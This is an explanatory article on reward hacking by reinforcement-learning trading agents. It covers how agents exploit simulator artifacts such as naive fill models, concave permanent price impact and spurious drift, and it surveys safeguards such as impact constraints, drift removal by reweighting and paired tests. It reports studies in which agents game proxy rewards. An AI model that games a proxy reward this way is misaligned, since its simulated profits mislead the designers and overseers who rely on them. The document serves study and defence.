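# Reward hacking through simulator artifacts in reinforcement learning for trading, and the safeguards against it

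## Trading agents, their simulators, and what counts as reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers compute after each step. In finance, researchers use it to choose portfolios, to quote prices at which a dealer will both buy and sell, and to trade large blocks of shares cheaply. Learning takes many trials, and in a real market every trial puts money at risk. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) notes that live testing is rarely feasible for academics and can be very expensive for firms. Trading agents therefore learn mostly in simulators, programs that imitate a market.

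No simulator copies a market exactly. Many of the differences are harmless. A simulator artifact is a feature of the simulated market that the real market lacks and that changes the agent's reward. An agent that trains with an artifact for long enough may learn to exploit it for reward that it could not earn in the real market. This behaviour is artifact exploitation, a form of what AI researchers call reward hacking.

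### An agent with shares to sell

Take an agent that must sell 2,000 shares of one stock within an hour. Once a minute it observes the state: the shares left, the time left and the current prices. It then picks an action, such as selling 200 shares now or waiting. Its reward is the cash from the sale, less what the same shares would have fetched at the price when the hour began. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, possibly with some randomness, and one full hour of selling is an episode. Training runs thousands of episodes and shifts the policy towards the actions that more reward followed. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

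$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The prices come from an order book. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept, and it waits if nobody takes the other side. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The exchange keeps waiting limit orders in its book, with offers to buy (bids) on one side and offers to sell (asks) on the other. The example book in Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, has bids for 18 shares at $585.33, 18 at $585.32, 150 at $585.10, 5 at $585.05 and 300 at $585.01. The lowest ask is for 200 shares at $585.94. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 61 cents, and the mid price is the point halfway between them, about $585.64.

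Suppose the agent sells 200 shares into this book with a market order. The order uses up the four highest bids and nine shares of the fifth, for an average of about $585.14 a share. That is 50 cents below the mid price, or $100 on the whole order. The sale also leaves $585.01 as the best bid, which lowers the mid price by 16 cents. A price change caused by the agent's own trading is called market impact, and more may follow once other traders notice the sale. A limit order would have avoided paying the spread but might never have traded, because exchanges generally fill the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the oldest first. A simulator needs a rule for all of this, called the fill model, which decides whether, when and at what price an order trades.

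Profit and loss is cash received minus cash paid, plus the current value of whatever the agent still holds. Some designers reward a risk-adjusted measure, commonly the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. An average excess return of 0.05% a day with a standard deviation of 1% gives a daily ratio of 0.05. Multiplying this by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 0.8.

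Simulated profit most easily diverges from real profit because of costs. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, write net return as the return on holdings minus separate terms for fees, spread, impact, delay, financing and the peculiarities of the trading venue. In a live account, the broker and the market make these deductions automatically. In a simulator, somebody has to program each one, and a term that is missing or too small inflates the reward for trading. The proxy reward therefore has to be distinguished from the true objective. The proxy reward is the number that training raises, usually simulated profit or a risk-adjusted version of it. The true objective is what the designer wants, usually profit after all costs in the real market, within risk limits and the law.

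### Four kinds of simulator

Historical replay is by far the most common kind, according to both Balch and colleagues and Coletta and colleagues. It plays back recorded market data, which the agent's orders do not change. After the agent has sold its 200 shares, the next recorded buyer still bids as though the sale had never happened. Coletta and colleagues point out that the error grows with the agent's activity, since each order takes the book further from the one the recorded traders saw. A more careful replay, such as the one Balch and colleagues built, gives a large order some impact by letting it use up recorded bids, but the recorded traders still cannot react to it. There is also only one historical path for each stock. *Limit Order Book Simulations* (Jain, Firoozye and colleagues, 2024) notes that a strategy fitted to that single path may learn features that arose by chance, while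 a strategy fitted to artificial data takes on the biases of whatever generated it.

A parametric price model generates such artificial data from a handful of equations. Some versions move the price at random, while others draw the arrival times of individual orders. If the draws are independent (a Poisson process), the model misses the way real orders cluster in time, as Jain and colleagues explain. Hawkes processes reproduce this clustering by making further orders more likely for a while after each order. A parametric model can generate unlimited data, but the simulated market responds to the agent only as the modeller specified, and does not respond at all if the modeller specified no response.

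Researchers can also populate a simulated market with programmed traders. Balch and colleagues used hundreds of "zero-intelligence" agents, which trade on noisy estimates of what a share is worth. Because these traders take the current price into account, a large sale alters what they do next. Balch and colleagues say it is unclear whether they behave like a real market. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) goes further, saying that hand-written traders struggle to reproduce the fine structure of real order flow.

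A learned simulator replaces them with a machine-learning model fitted to recorded orders, typically a neural network that generates the next order from the recent ones. *TradeFM* (2026) proposes its model as a simulator for training execution agents. Such a model can react to the agent, but its reactions are learned from records in which the agent never took part. Coletta and colleagues distinguish realism in isolation, meaning that the simulated market looks right when left alone, from interactive realism, meaning that it also responds plausibly to an outsider's orders. Replay is realistic in isolation by definition, but it lacks interactive realism because the recorded orders don't change in response to the agent.

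Measurements of interactive realism are recent. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, fed runs of 100 market orders into five learned simulators for each of five stocks. In real markets, the price moves roughly with the square root of the size of such a series, an exponent of 0.5. All the simulators showed impact without being trained to, with exponents between 0.63 and 1.21. In a separate run, the researchers stopped trading and tracked whether the price recovered. Real impact shrinks to about half its peak by the time ten times the trading period has passed. They observed no decay in the learned simulators, which they tentatively attribute to the models' short memory. An agent trained in these simulators therefore sees its own price moves last longer than they would in a real market.

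### Reward hacking, defined

The first formal definition of reward hacking came in 2022 from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who name algorithmic trading among the uses where it could be catastrophic. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Formally, there must be two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

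Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner is worse off. If the proxy reward counts two of the rooms, earning more can never leave the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. (Less trivial unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies is finite.) Nearly every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so calling a trading reward hackable is not very informative. Whether training finds the bad policy is an empirical question. The theorem also does not directly cover flawed simulators, because it compares two rewards in the same environment,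 while a simulator may differ from the market in how one state follows another as well as in what it credits to the agent. The inequality still makes sense with simulated profit on one side and real profit on the other, but the proof does not carry over automatically.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt supplied early experimental evidence, also in 2022. They deliberately built faulty proxy rewards for several environments and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold. Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of the study's nine settings. A trading simulator that looked safe with a weak agent may therefore not be safe with a stronger one. Later work has mostly studied language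 models. *SimHack* (2026) found that the rate of hacking at the start of a language model's training does not reliably predict when hacking will become dominant.

Reinforcement learning agents have long exploited flaws in their simulators. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay by one of the researchers involved, describes a simulated running robot that found an unintended solution. According to Skalse and colleagues, the robot cartwheeled and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Zhu and Cai list possible trading equivalents: dealing at a price that nobody could have known yet, profiting from a reward that the programmer scaled with future data, or trading in volumes that would have moved a real market. The first two are cases of look-ahead, in which information from after the decision reaches the agent or its reward. Both this list and the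 remark in *Agentic Trading* (2026) that policies can exploit a backtester's artifacts are warnings about what an algorithm can learn, not measurements.

### Three lookalikes

Fitting noise in past data also produces simulated profits that later disappear. This can happen even in a flawless simulator, if the agent memorises coincidences, such as a stock happening to rise on Tuesdays in 2019. A held-out test, on data not used in training or in choosing the strategy, tends to expose this overfitting but may not expose a simulator artifact. If a simulator omits the spread, it does so on the held-out days too, and the policy still earns false profits in the test.

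A reward function can also encode the wrong preference. An agent rewarded for raw profit, with no deduction for risk, may put everything into one volatile stock. It would do the same in a real market, and would sometimes make money. This is reward hacking by the definition above, since the proxy differs from the true objective, but improving the simulator will not fix it.

Market manipulation is harder to classify. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders without intending to trade on them, to mislead others about supply or demand. It is typically illegal, and it can be profitable in a real market because real traders fall for it. Coletta and colleagues distinguish spoofing from their own attacks on a learned simulator, which exploit weaknesses in the neural network and never cancel an order just to stop it from trading. But a spoofer can also benefit from a simulator's flaws. If simulated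 traders are easier to fool than real ones, part but not all of the spoofer's simulated profit is an artifact.

### The paired test

We can distinguish these cases by scoring a trained policy in the flawed simulator and then, without retraining, in a version that differs only in having the flaw corrected. The policy exploits the flaw if it outperforms a baseline, such as an untrained policy or no trading, in the flawed simulator but loses that advantage in the corrected one. A lower score alone is not enough evidence, because a correction such as higher fees lowers the score of almost every policy that trades, including those that don't exploit the flaw.

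Suppose a simulator uses the order book from earlier but fills every order at the mid price, as simple backtesters do. An agent learns to buy 200 shares whenever it expects all prices to rise by 10 cents and to sell them a minute later, and its forecasts are always right. At the mid price, it makes $20 each time. In a corrected simulator, it buys at the ask of $585.94, sells into the bids, which are now 10 cents higher, and loses about $141. Not trading earns zero in both simulators. Since the forecasts are correct, the profit comes from the fill model rather than from fitted noise.

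It is hard to build two test markets that differ only in whether they respond to an agent's orders. Balch and colleagues compared test orders in replay and among programmed traders, but those two markets differ in many other ways, including the unit of time, so a difference in results has no single cause. Nigmatulin and colleagues came closer. They ran each series of orders twice from the same starting data and random seeds, once with the orders visible to the learned model and once with them hidden, so they could separate the model's reaction from the mechanical effect of removing shares from the book. This is impossible in a real market, which can't be rerun without the orders. But even a corrected simulator may have other flaws, so a policy that passes the test for one flaw may be exploiting another.

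A policy that does well in simulation and then loses money in live trading may have exploited simulator artifacts, but its signal may also have faded as other investors found it, or fees or market conditions may have changed. According to Zhu and Cai, even an audited record of live trading does not settle causality. Some of the loss in performance may also be statistical. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "simulation optimization bias": whoever picks the best-scoring policy in an imperfect simulator will on average overestimate it, even if the simulator's errors lean in neither direction. Suppose two policies are both worth nothing, and a separate coin toss gives each a simulated score of +1 or −1. The better of the two scores averages +0.5. A policy chosen this way can therefore be expected to do somewhat worse in live trading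 than in simulation, even if no single flaw is responsible.

A safeguard is any change meant to prevent or expose the exploitation of simulator artifacts. It can be made to the simulator, to the reward or policy, or to the evaluation. Repairing the simulator, for example by charging the spread, fixes a known flaw. Penalizing turnover in the reward, or putting a hard cap on the policy's order size, may also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws, but it could suppress worthwhile trades. Evaluation shows researchers whether a repaired simulator or a capped policy worked, though it doesn't change what the agent has learned.

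## Theory: how an optimiser finds free profit in a flawed market model

A designer can sometimes prove, before training any agent, that a simulated market offers free profit. The mathematics comes from research on which price models are plausible. Researchers reject a model if a trader could start with nothing and expect to make money in it, because real traders would soon compete such profits away. Many of their proofs construct the strategy that would earn the false profit, so simulator designers can also treat the proofs as warnings. Two of these results apply directly to trading agents. One is about how the price responds to the agent's own orders, and the other is about the average direction in which simulated prices move.

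### Profitable round trips

A round trip is a series of trades whose purchases and sales cancel out, leaving the trader's holdings unchanged. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. Unlike spoofing, it involves no deception. They imagine a trader who has no opinion on where the price is heading but has closely studied how trades move it. A reinforcement learning agent in a simulator with a fixed price-impact rule is in much the same position after enough episodes.

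Temporary impact worsens the price of the current order only, while permanent impact also shifts the price for every later order. Suppose a simulator has only permanent impact, and each time unit of trading moves the price by 0.01 times the square root of the trading rate. The agent buys 100 units over 4 time units. Its rate is 25, so the price rises by 0.05 per time unit, or 0.20 in total, and the average purchase is 0.10 above the starting price. The agent then sells everything over 1 time unit. At a rate of 100, the price falls by only 0.10, from 0.20 above the starting price to 0.10 above it, so the average sale is 0.15 above the starting price. The agent has made a profit of 0.05 per unit, or 5 in total, and holds nothing. It can immediately repeat the trade from the new price.

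The profit exists because fast selling pushes the price down by less than slow buying pushed it up. Let $f(v)$ be the price change per unit of time at trading rate $v$. Buying $X$ units at rate $v_1$ and selling them at rate $v_2$ earns

$$\frac{X^2}{2}\left(\frac{f(v_1)}{v_1}-\frac{f(v_2)}{v_2}\right)$$

on average, even if the price also moves at random, because random moves with a mean of zero add nothing to the expected profit. Each fraction is the price change per unit traded. The bracket is zero for every pair of rates only if that ratio never varies, which makes $f$ a straight line through the origin with the same slope for purchases and sales. With $f(v) = 0.002v$, for example, the purchase still raises the price by 0.20, but the sale now brings it all the way back, both averages are 0.10 above the start, and the agent earns nothing. Under a concave rule such as the square root, where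 impact grows less than proportionally, the profitable pattern is to buy slowly and sell fast. Under a convex rule it is the reverse.

Huberman and Stanzl prove the general result for a series of separate trades. Permanent impact must be linear in the size of each trade to rule out quasi-arbitrage, which is a sequence of round trips whose expected profit and Sharpe ratio both grow without limit. In the square-root example, if the agent trades 400 units instead of 100 over the same times, its expected profit rises from 5 to 40 but the standard deviation of its result only quadruples, so its Sharpe ratio doubles. A bigger round trip is always better, so there is no best strategy. An agent that learned this pattern in training would keep increasing its order size until it reached a limit in the program.

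Charging the spread does not solve the problem. At a cost of 0.03 per unit on each trade, the agent loses 1 on the 100-unit round trip but makes 16 on the 400-unit one. Costs that rise steeply with trading speed are more effective. According to *Hedging, Arbitrage, and Optimality with Superlinear Frictions*, if fast trading makes execution prices arbitrarily bad, an optimal strategy exists even in a market with arbitrage, because the trader cannot scale the arbitrage up at will. The false profit is then finite, though the agent still has a reason to pursue it.

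Free profit can remain even if impact fades over time. In *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, Gatheral (2010) examines which combinations of impact and decay prevent round trips from making money on average. He shows that exponential decay, a common assumption in which impact fades by a fixed percentage per unit of time, does so only if impact is linear. If each price change in the square-root example fades by half roughly every seven time units, the 100-unit round trip still earns about 2. Faster decay would make this trade unprofitable, but Gatheral's result implies that some other round trip would still be profitable.

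### Restricting the impact function

Designers have good reason to choose a concave impact function, because it fits the data. *How efficiency shapes market impact* (Farmer, Gerig and colleagues, 2010) describes the measured impact of large orders as concave in their size, and Nigmatulin and colleagues judged their learned simulators against a square-root rule. But such measurements can mix temporary and permanent effects. Huberman and Stanzl note that several empirical papers treated the two as identical and suggested nonlinear functions. Taken literally, those estimates would make price manipulation feasible. Huberman and Stanzl suggest that the papers may instead have been wrong to equate the two effects, or to assume that impact stays the same over time. A designer who fits a curve to total impact and uses it as the permanent rule can therefore allow price manipulation in the simulator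 while trying to make it realistic.

As a safeguard, the designer can separate permanent from temporary price impact, making the permanent part linear in the trading rate and putting the curvature into the temporary part, which Huberman and Stanzl show can take a more general form. If the impact fades, the designer also has to check its shape against the speed of decay, using inequalities that Gatheral derives.

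Linear price impact can still allow free profit if its slope changes over time. Suppose each unit traded moves the price by 0.002 in the morning and by 0.001 in the afternoon. An agent that buys 100 units in the morning pays an average of 0.10 above the starting price. It then sells them in the afternoon for an average of 0.15 above the starting price, again making a profit of 5. Huberman and Stanzl derive a condition on how liquidity can vary without allowing such profits. This condition matters to anyone who calibrates a simulator separately for different hours of the day.

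Simulators with several assets need a further check, because trading one asset can move the price of another. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (Schneider and Lillo, 2016) extends Gatheral's framework to this cross-impact and derives limits on its size and form that researchers can check against data. For example, if buying a unit of stock A raises the price of stock B by 0.001, while trading B leaves A unchanged, an agent can buy 100 units of B and then 100 of A, which lifts B by 0.10. It then sells B at the higher price, followed by A. If each stock's impact on itself is linear and permanent, those effects cancel, and the agent makes a profit of 10. In this linear model, some sequence of this kind is profitable unless A moves B exactly as much as B moves A per unit traded.

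*FlowOE* (Li and Chen, 2025) applies the split between permanent and temporary impact. Its simulated agent sells 10,000 shares in 100 steps over one trading day, at a starting price of $100. Permanent impact is linear in the trading rate, while temporary impact is the rate raised to a power of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 in the reported comparisons. Li and Chen explain that concave permanent impact could create "money machine" strategies. Their experiments vary only the curvature of temporary impact, so they do not measure how much false profit linear permanent impact prevents.

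An agent that may only sell, like Li and Chen's, could not complete a round trip, but a concave rule for permanent impact would still distort what it learns. Under the square-root rule from earlier, selling 100 units over 4 time units costs an average of 0.10 per unit, while selling them over 1 time unit costs 0.05, so the agent would learn to sell too fast. Under the linear rule, both speeds cost 0.10, and the choice between them correctly depends on temporary impact and risk.

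A simulator can rule out profitable round trips and still be unrealistic. Historical replay meets this condition because its permanent impact is a straight line with a slope of zero, but it lets an agent trade in sizes that no real market would absorb.

### Drift that exists only in the sample

Drift is the average rate at which a price rises or falls. A simulator fitted to past prices usually reproduces their drift. But drift is very hard to estimate. With a daily volatility of 1% and 1,000 days of data (about four years), the standard error of the mean daily return is 1% divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.03%. An asset with no true drift will quite often show an average return of that size by chance. Reducing the error to a tenth would take a hundred times as much data, or about 400 years.

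Now suppose an agent trains in a simulator with a spurious drift of 0.03% a day. Its reward is the expected gain minus a penalty for variance. If it holds a position of $h$ units of money, the reward per day is

$$\mu h - \frac{g}{2}\sigma^2 h^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, $\sigma$ the volatility and $g$ the agent's risk aversion. The best position is $h = \mu/(g\sigma^2)$. With $\mu = 0.0003$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, this comes to $3/g$ units. In the simulator, the position appears to be worth $0.00045/g$ a day after the penalty. In a market without drift, the gain is zero and the risk remains, so the same position is worth minus $0.00045/g$. With forty uncorrelated instruments, each with a spurious drift of this size, both figures are forty times as large.

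More simulated data will not reveal the mistake. If a designer generates 100,000 paths of 30 days each, the agent learns from three million days, and across them the drift is more than fifty standard errors from zero. Noise in the historical record has become a reliable feature of the simulated market. Testing the agent on fresh paths from the same simulator would show the same false profit.

Researchers at JP Morgan and Imperial College London encountered this problem in deep hedging, a method that trains a neural network in a simulator to offset the risk of a portfolio containing options by trading. A call option pays the amount by which a price ends above a fixed level, the strike, and a put option pays the amount by which it ends below. In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) mention that a model trained on the S&P 500 index from 2015 to 2021 may learn that buying calls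 is a winning strategy. Selling puts also tends to make money on average, with an occasional large loss. They object that the agent relies too heavily on the estimated size of the returns and on their persistence, although they do not regard the effects themselves as statistical errors.

They call a market free from statistical arbitrage if no strategy starting from an empty portfolio has a positive expected gain after costs, and they prove exactly when this holds. Let $H_T$ be the final value of an instrument. Then, for every instrument and at every time $t$, the simulator must satisfy

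$$\text{bid}_t \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[H_T \mid \text{information at } t\right] \;\le\; \text{ask}_t .$$

The bid and ask here are the prices for a very small trade, including trading costs. If the expected final value exceeded the ask, an agent could expect to profit by buying a little and holding it to the end. If it were below the bid, the agent could expect to profit by selling. When the expected final value always lies between the bid and the ask, no small trade has a positive expected gain, so neither does any strategy made up of such trades. Larger trades don't help, because the theorem assumes that the cost per unit never falls with size. Without trading costs, the current price must equal the expected final value, which makes the price a martingale.

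The condition compares the cost with the total drift over the remaining period. A cost of 0.1% exceeds the gain from a drift of 0.03% a day over three days, but not over four. Realistic trading costs may therefore keep an agent from exploiting false drift within the day but not over a month.

### Reweighting the simulated paths

Buehler and colleagues remove the drift by reweighting the simulated paths. They generate paths from the fitted simulator, then train a policy that starts with an empty portfolio to find the best statistical arbitrage. The policy is trained to minimise the average of $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is its gain on a path after costs. They then weight each path in proportion to $e^{-G}$, so the more the policy gained on a path, the less that path counts. Finally, they train the hedging agent on the weighted paths.

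In a one-step example, a share rises by $1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise falls by $1, so its drift is 20 cents. Trading it costs 10 cents per share. The policy that minimises the average of $e^{-G}$ buys about a tenth of a share, which after costs gains roughly 9 cents if the price rises and loses 11 if it falls. Weighting the outcomes in proportion to $e^{-G}$ changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%. The drift is then 10 cents, equal to the trading cost, so buying the share no longer has a positive expected gain.

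The match holds because no small extra purchase can improve an optimal policy. The effect of such a purchase on the average of $e^{-G}$ depends on its expected gain with each path weighted by $e^{-G}$, so its expected gain under these new weights cannot be positive. A 2021 follow-up by the same four researchers, also titled *Deep Hedging*, calls the result a near-martingale measure. It also proves that the new weights depart from the original ones as little as possible, by a criterion that depends on how the search policy values risk.

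The guarantee has two conditions. First, the simulator must contain no classic arbitrage, meaning a chance of profit with no risk of loss. Arbitrage that exists in the simulator but not in the market, called ghost arbitrage, would leave the search without a finite optimum. Buehler and colleagues therefore describe option prices in a form that rules out inconsistent sets of prices. Second, the search must find the optimum. If it misses the lowest possible average of $e^{-G}$ by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, a later agent with risk aversion $\lambda$ can still obtain a risk-adjusted gain of up to $\log(1+\varepsilon)/\lambda$. For a 1% miss, that is about $0.01/\lambda$, though in practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$. The bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so it offers little protection when the later agent's reward is raw profit.

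In the original paper, Buehler and colleagues first tested the reweighting on a textbook price model for which they knew the correct weights, with an annual drift of 5% and a volatility of 15%. They trained on a million paths of 30 trading days and checked the weights on another million. The weights converged on the theoretical ones. In another test on 100,000 paths, they priced options as if volatility were 20% when it was really 15%, which made selling options profitable. The reweighting correctly gave more weight to turbulent paths and less to calm ones.

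The more realistic test used 100,000 simulated 30-day paths from a statistical model fitted to the Euro Stoxx 50 index and its options. The options were puts and calls with three maturities and strikes from 85% to 115% of the index level. With trading costs of 0.001, reweighting the paths brought the expected gains on the options within the cost of trading. Two new networks were then trained to look for statistical arbitrage, one on the original paths and one on the weighted paths. On the weighted paths, the gains centred on zero.

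This check was somewhat lenient. The new networks faced costs of 0.002, twice the level used to compute the weights, and they trained on the same simulated paths. Doubling the cost was a deliberate and sensible way to leave a margin for numerical error, but the test therefore does not show how much profit remained at the original cost. The results also appear mainly as plots, without a number for any remaining gain.

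The follow-up also tested a generative adversarial network, a simulator that learns to produce data a second network cannot distinguish from real data. The task was to hedge an option that pays a fixed sum if the index ends above a certain level. Buehler and colleagues trained one hedging network on the original paths, one on the weighted paths, and a third only to find statistical arbitrage. Their theory says that the hedge learned on the original paths is the sum of a clean hedge and a separate bet on drift when trading is free. When they subtracted the third network's trades from the first network's, the distribution of profits matched that of the hedge trained on weighted paths. This suggests that the first network had learned to bet on the simulator's drift, but it doesn't show whether that drift was false.

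They then changed the probabilities of the simulated paths to represent markets that differ from the training data. They tried a small and a larger change, with relative entropies (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) of 0.05 and 0.5. Even the small change could noticeably worsen the ordinary hedge's results, while the results of the hedge trained on weighted paths hardly changed. They chose changes that would hurt a strategy relying on drift, so the test is evidence about how the hedges perform when the drift disappears, not about their average performance in a real market.

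A designer can also remove drift while building the simulator. Wiese, Wood and colleagues did this for share indices in *Multi-Asset Spot and Option Market Simulation* (2021). They explained that drift is the most obvious statistical arbitrage for a deep hedging agent to exploit, and that daily data can't establish it with any confidence. Their simulator draws each day's logarithmic return from a normal distribution with variance $\nu^2$ and mean $-\nu^2/2$, where a neural network sets $\nu$ from recent market conditions. The negative mean offsets the upward effect of variance on the expected price, so tomorrow's expected price equals today's price.

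The constraint is simple and needs no search for arbitrage, but it imposes a normal distribution on each day's return. Wiese and colleagues do not claim that real returns are normal, and they leave a looser constraint to future work. Extreme days may therefore be too rare in the simulator, which could mislead an agent that sells protection against them. The constraint also applies only to the index, so option prices can still drift. Wiese and colleagues refer to the reweighting method for option prices.

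### The cost of removing real drift

Some drift is real, such as the premium investors may earn for holding shares or for selling insurance against a crash, and an agent trained without drift will not seek that premium. Buehler and colleagues show that, without trading costs, the policy learned on weighted paths equals the policy learned on the original paths minus the best statistical arbitrage strategy. They do not report how much the agent gives up by losing that strategy.

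In the earlier example, if the drift of 0.03% a day is real, an agent that ignores it forgoes $0.00045/g$ a day after the risk penalty, which equals the loss from trading on the drift when it is false. If the drift is either entirely real or entirely false, the full position is therefore worth taking only when the chance that the drift is real exceeds one half. The best position is the full one multiplied by that chance, so shrinking an uncertain drift may be better than deleting it.

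Whether it is acceptable to remove all statistical arbitrage from the simulator depends on the agent's true objective. A hedging agent is supposed to reduce risk, and betting on drift distracts it from that. For an agent that is supposed to find profitable trades, full removal defeats the purpose, because once the simulator contains no statistical arbitrage and trading costs are higher than those used to compute the weights, the best policy from an empty portfolio is not to trade. Such an agent needs some predictable returns in its simulator, and somebody has to judge which of them are real.

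Reweighting also does not fix the problem of profitable round trips. The theorems of Buehler and colleagues allow costs to rise with the size of a trade, but they assume that the agent's trades do not change the simulated price paths. They therefore do not cover an agent whose orders permanently move the price, and a simulator with both flaws needs a separate repair for each.

### From an incentive to a learned policy

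These proofs show that a profitable policy exists in the flawed simulator, and therefore that the proxy reward favours it, but not that a given learning algorithm will find it. Huberman and Stanzl, and Gatheral, analyse price models without a learning agent.

Random price movements can make the profit hard for a learner to detect. Suppose the price in the square-root example also fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 per time unit. The 100-unit round trip earns 5 on average, but the standard deviation of its result is about 129. The agent would have to repeat that exact trade roughly 2,700 times for its average profit to be two standard errors above zero. A simulator can easily run that many repetitions, but an agent exploring at random rarely repeats one exact trade. It has to discover the combination of slow buying followed by fast selling, and it may earn nothing from learning only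 half of it. A short episode, a small cap on orders or a ban on buying may make the pattern impossible.

False drift is easier to find, because holding the asset earns it. The networks of Buehler and colleagues had a further advantage, because their simulated prices did not depend on the agent's trades and the training method could calculate directly, rather than by trial and error, how a small change in each trade would affect the final result. Their success in finding statistical arbitrage is therefore weaker evidence that an agent learning from noisy rewards alone would find it. But an agent's failure to find a profitable round trip is not a lasting safeguard, since the experiments of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt suggest that it may find one after an upgrade.

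## Experiments with order-book simulators: fills, queues and market impact

The proofs do not establish how much false profit an agent makes in a working simulator. Experiments with order-book simulators provide some figures, mostly for limit orders. A market order is fairly easy to simulate, because the book shows the prices at which it would trade. A limit order may trade within a second, within an hour or never, and recorded data cannot show which, because the agent's order was not in the recorded market. The fill model therefore has to rely on assumptions about when limit orders trade. These assumptions matter most for market makers, who keep both a bid and an ask in the book and try to earn the spread between them.

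### How a simulator fills a limit order

Suppose an agent posts a bid for 10 shares at $50.00. Other traders already have bids for 600 shares at that price, and bids for another 200 shares later join the queue behind the agent. On most exchanges, the agent buys nothing until the bids ahead of it have been filled or cancelled.

The crudest fill models check only the price. They fill the agent's order at $50.00 as soon as anyone trades at that price, even if only 50 shares traded and all of them would have gone to orders ahead of it in the queue. Other models count the shares traded but put the agent's order at the front of the queue. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Market-Making* (Lalor and Swishchuk, 2024) describes this assumption as common in research on high-frequency trading.

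A simulator can also produce a realistic number of fills at the wrong times if it draws them at random, regardless of where the price goes next. In a real market, the price cannot fall below $50.00 until every bid at $50.00 has been filled or cancelled. An agent bidding $50.00 is therefore almost certain to buy if the price is about to fall, but may well miss the purchase if the price is about to rise. Fills drawn at random in this way leave out this effect, which economists call adverse selection.

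Market data often lack the information needed to model the queue. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on order books reconstructed from eight months of 2010 data for ten securities. Their data gave the trades and the total volume at each of five price levels. If the total shrank without a trade, somebody had cancelled an order, but the data did not show whether that order was ahead of the agent's or behind it. They assumed that cancellations were spread evenly through the queue. In the example above, if traders cancel bids for 200 of the 800 other shares, an average of 150 of those cancelled shares would be ahead of the agent, leaving 450 ahead.

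Other assumptions are just as easy to program. The simulator in *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (Vyetrenko and Xu, 2019) can cancel orders from the front of the queue, from the back or at random. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026), the simulated traders cancel from the back first. If all 200 shares are cancelled from the back, the agent still has 600 ahead of it. A market order to sell 500 shares is then filled before it reaches the agent's order, but would typically reach it under Spooner and Savani's assumption. A designer without better data could score the same policy under each assumption, which would at least show whether its profit depends on the choice.

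### Adverse price moves after a fill

The cost of adverse selection can be estimated. DeLise (2024), in *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill*, starts from a market in which the spread is one tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows. In each period the mid price rises by a tick, falls by a tick or stays where it is. A bid at the best price always trades if the price falls, and otherwise trades with probability $R$. Let $P(U)$ and $P(D)$ be the probabilities of a rise and a fall, and $d$ the change in the mid price in ticks. Then the average change in a period in which the bid trades is

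$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid \text{fill}] = \frac{R\,P(U) - P(D)}{P(D) + R\,(1 - P(D))}.$$

If rises and falls are equally likely, this is negative whenever $R$ is below one. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to an ask.

To put numbers on the formula, DeLise ran a simple market-making strategy in ten-year US Treasury futures for seven hours on 21 November 2023, using simulated orders. The strategy posted one contract at the best bid and one at the best ask. Once it had bought or sold, it posted only the order that would close the position. Software from Trading Technologies matched the orders against the live market and tracked their places in the queue. About a third of the 1,683 orders never traded.

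In a typical second, the price had a 1.73% chance of falling, and an order that faced no adverse move had a 1.8% chance of trading. About half of all fills therefore came from the price moving against the order. The formula gives an average drift of −0.48 ticks, and the average across the recorded fills was −0.45. A buyer at the best bid pays half a tick less than the mid price, so the drift cancelled nearly all of the apparent gain before fees.

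These figures come from one instrument on one day, and the benchmark is also a simulator. DeLise says that the simulator's execution prices were very close to those of live orders but does not publish the comparison. The estimate also depends on the sample and the time step. On another day, DeLise measured the rates per order-book event instead of per second. Putting those rates into the formula gives a drift of about −0.75 ticks, enough to turn the half-tick gain into a loss.

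DeLise tested three fill models on data from the other day, 30 November 2023, running the same trading strategy with each and comparing the results with the live simulation, in which 1,985 of 3,305 orders were filled. A model in which the next market order always fills the agent produced 11,859 fills, about six times as many as the live simulation, and a vastly different profit. A model that drew the waiting time for each fill from an exponential distribution produced 1,134 fills, but the strategy still made a good profit. DeLise's own model, which also guarantees a fill when the price moves against an order, produced 2,259 fills and came much closer than the others to the live simulation's profit.

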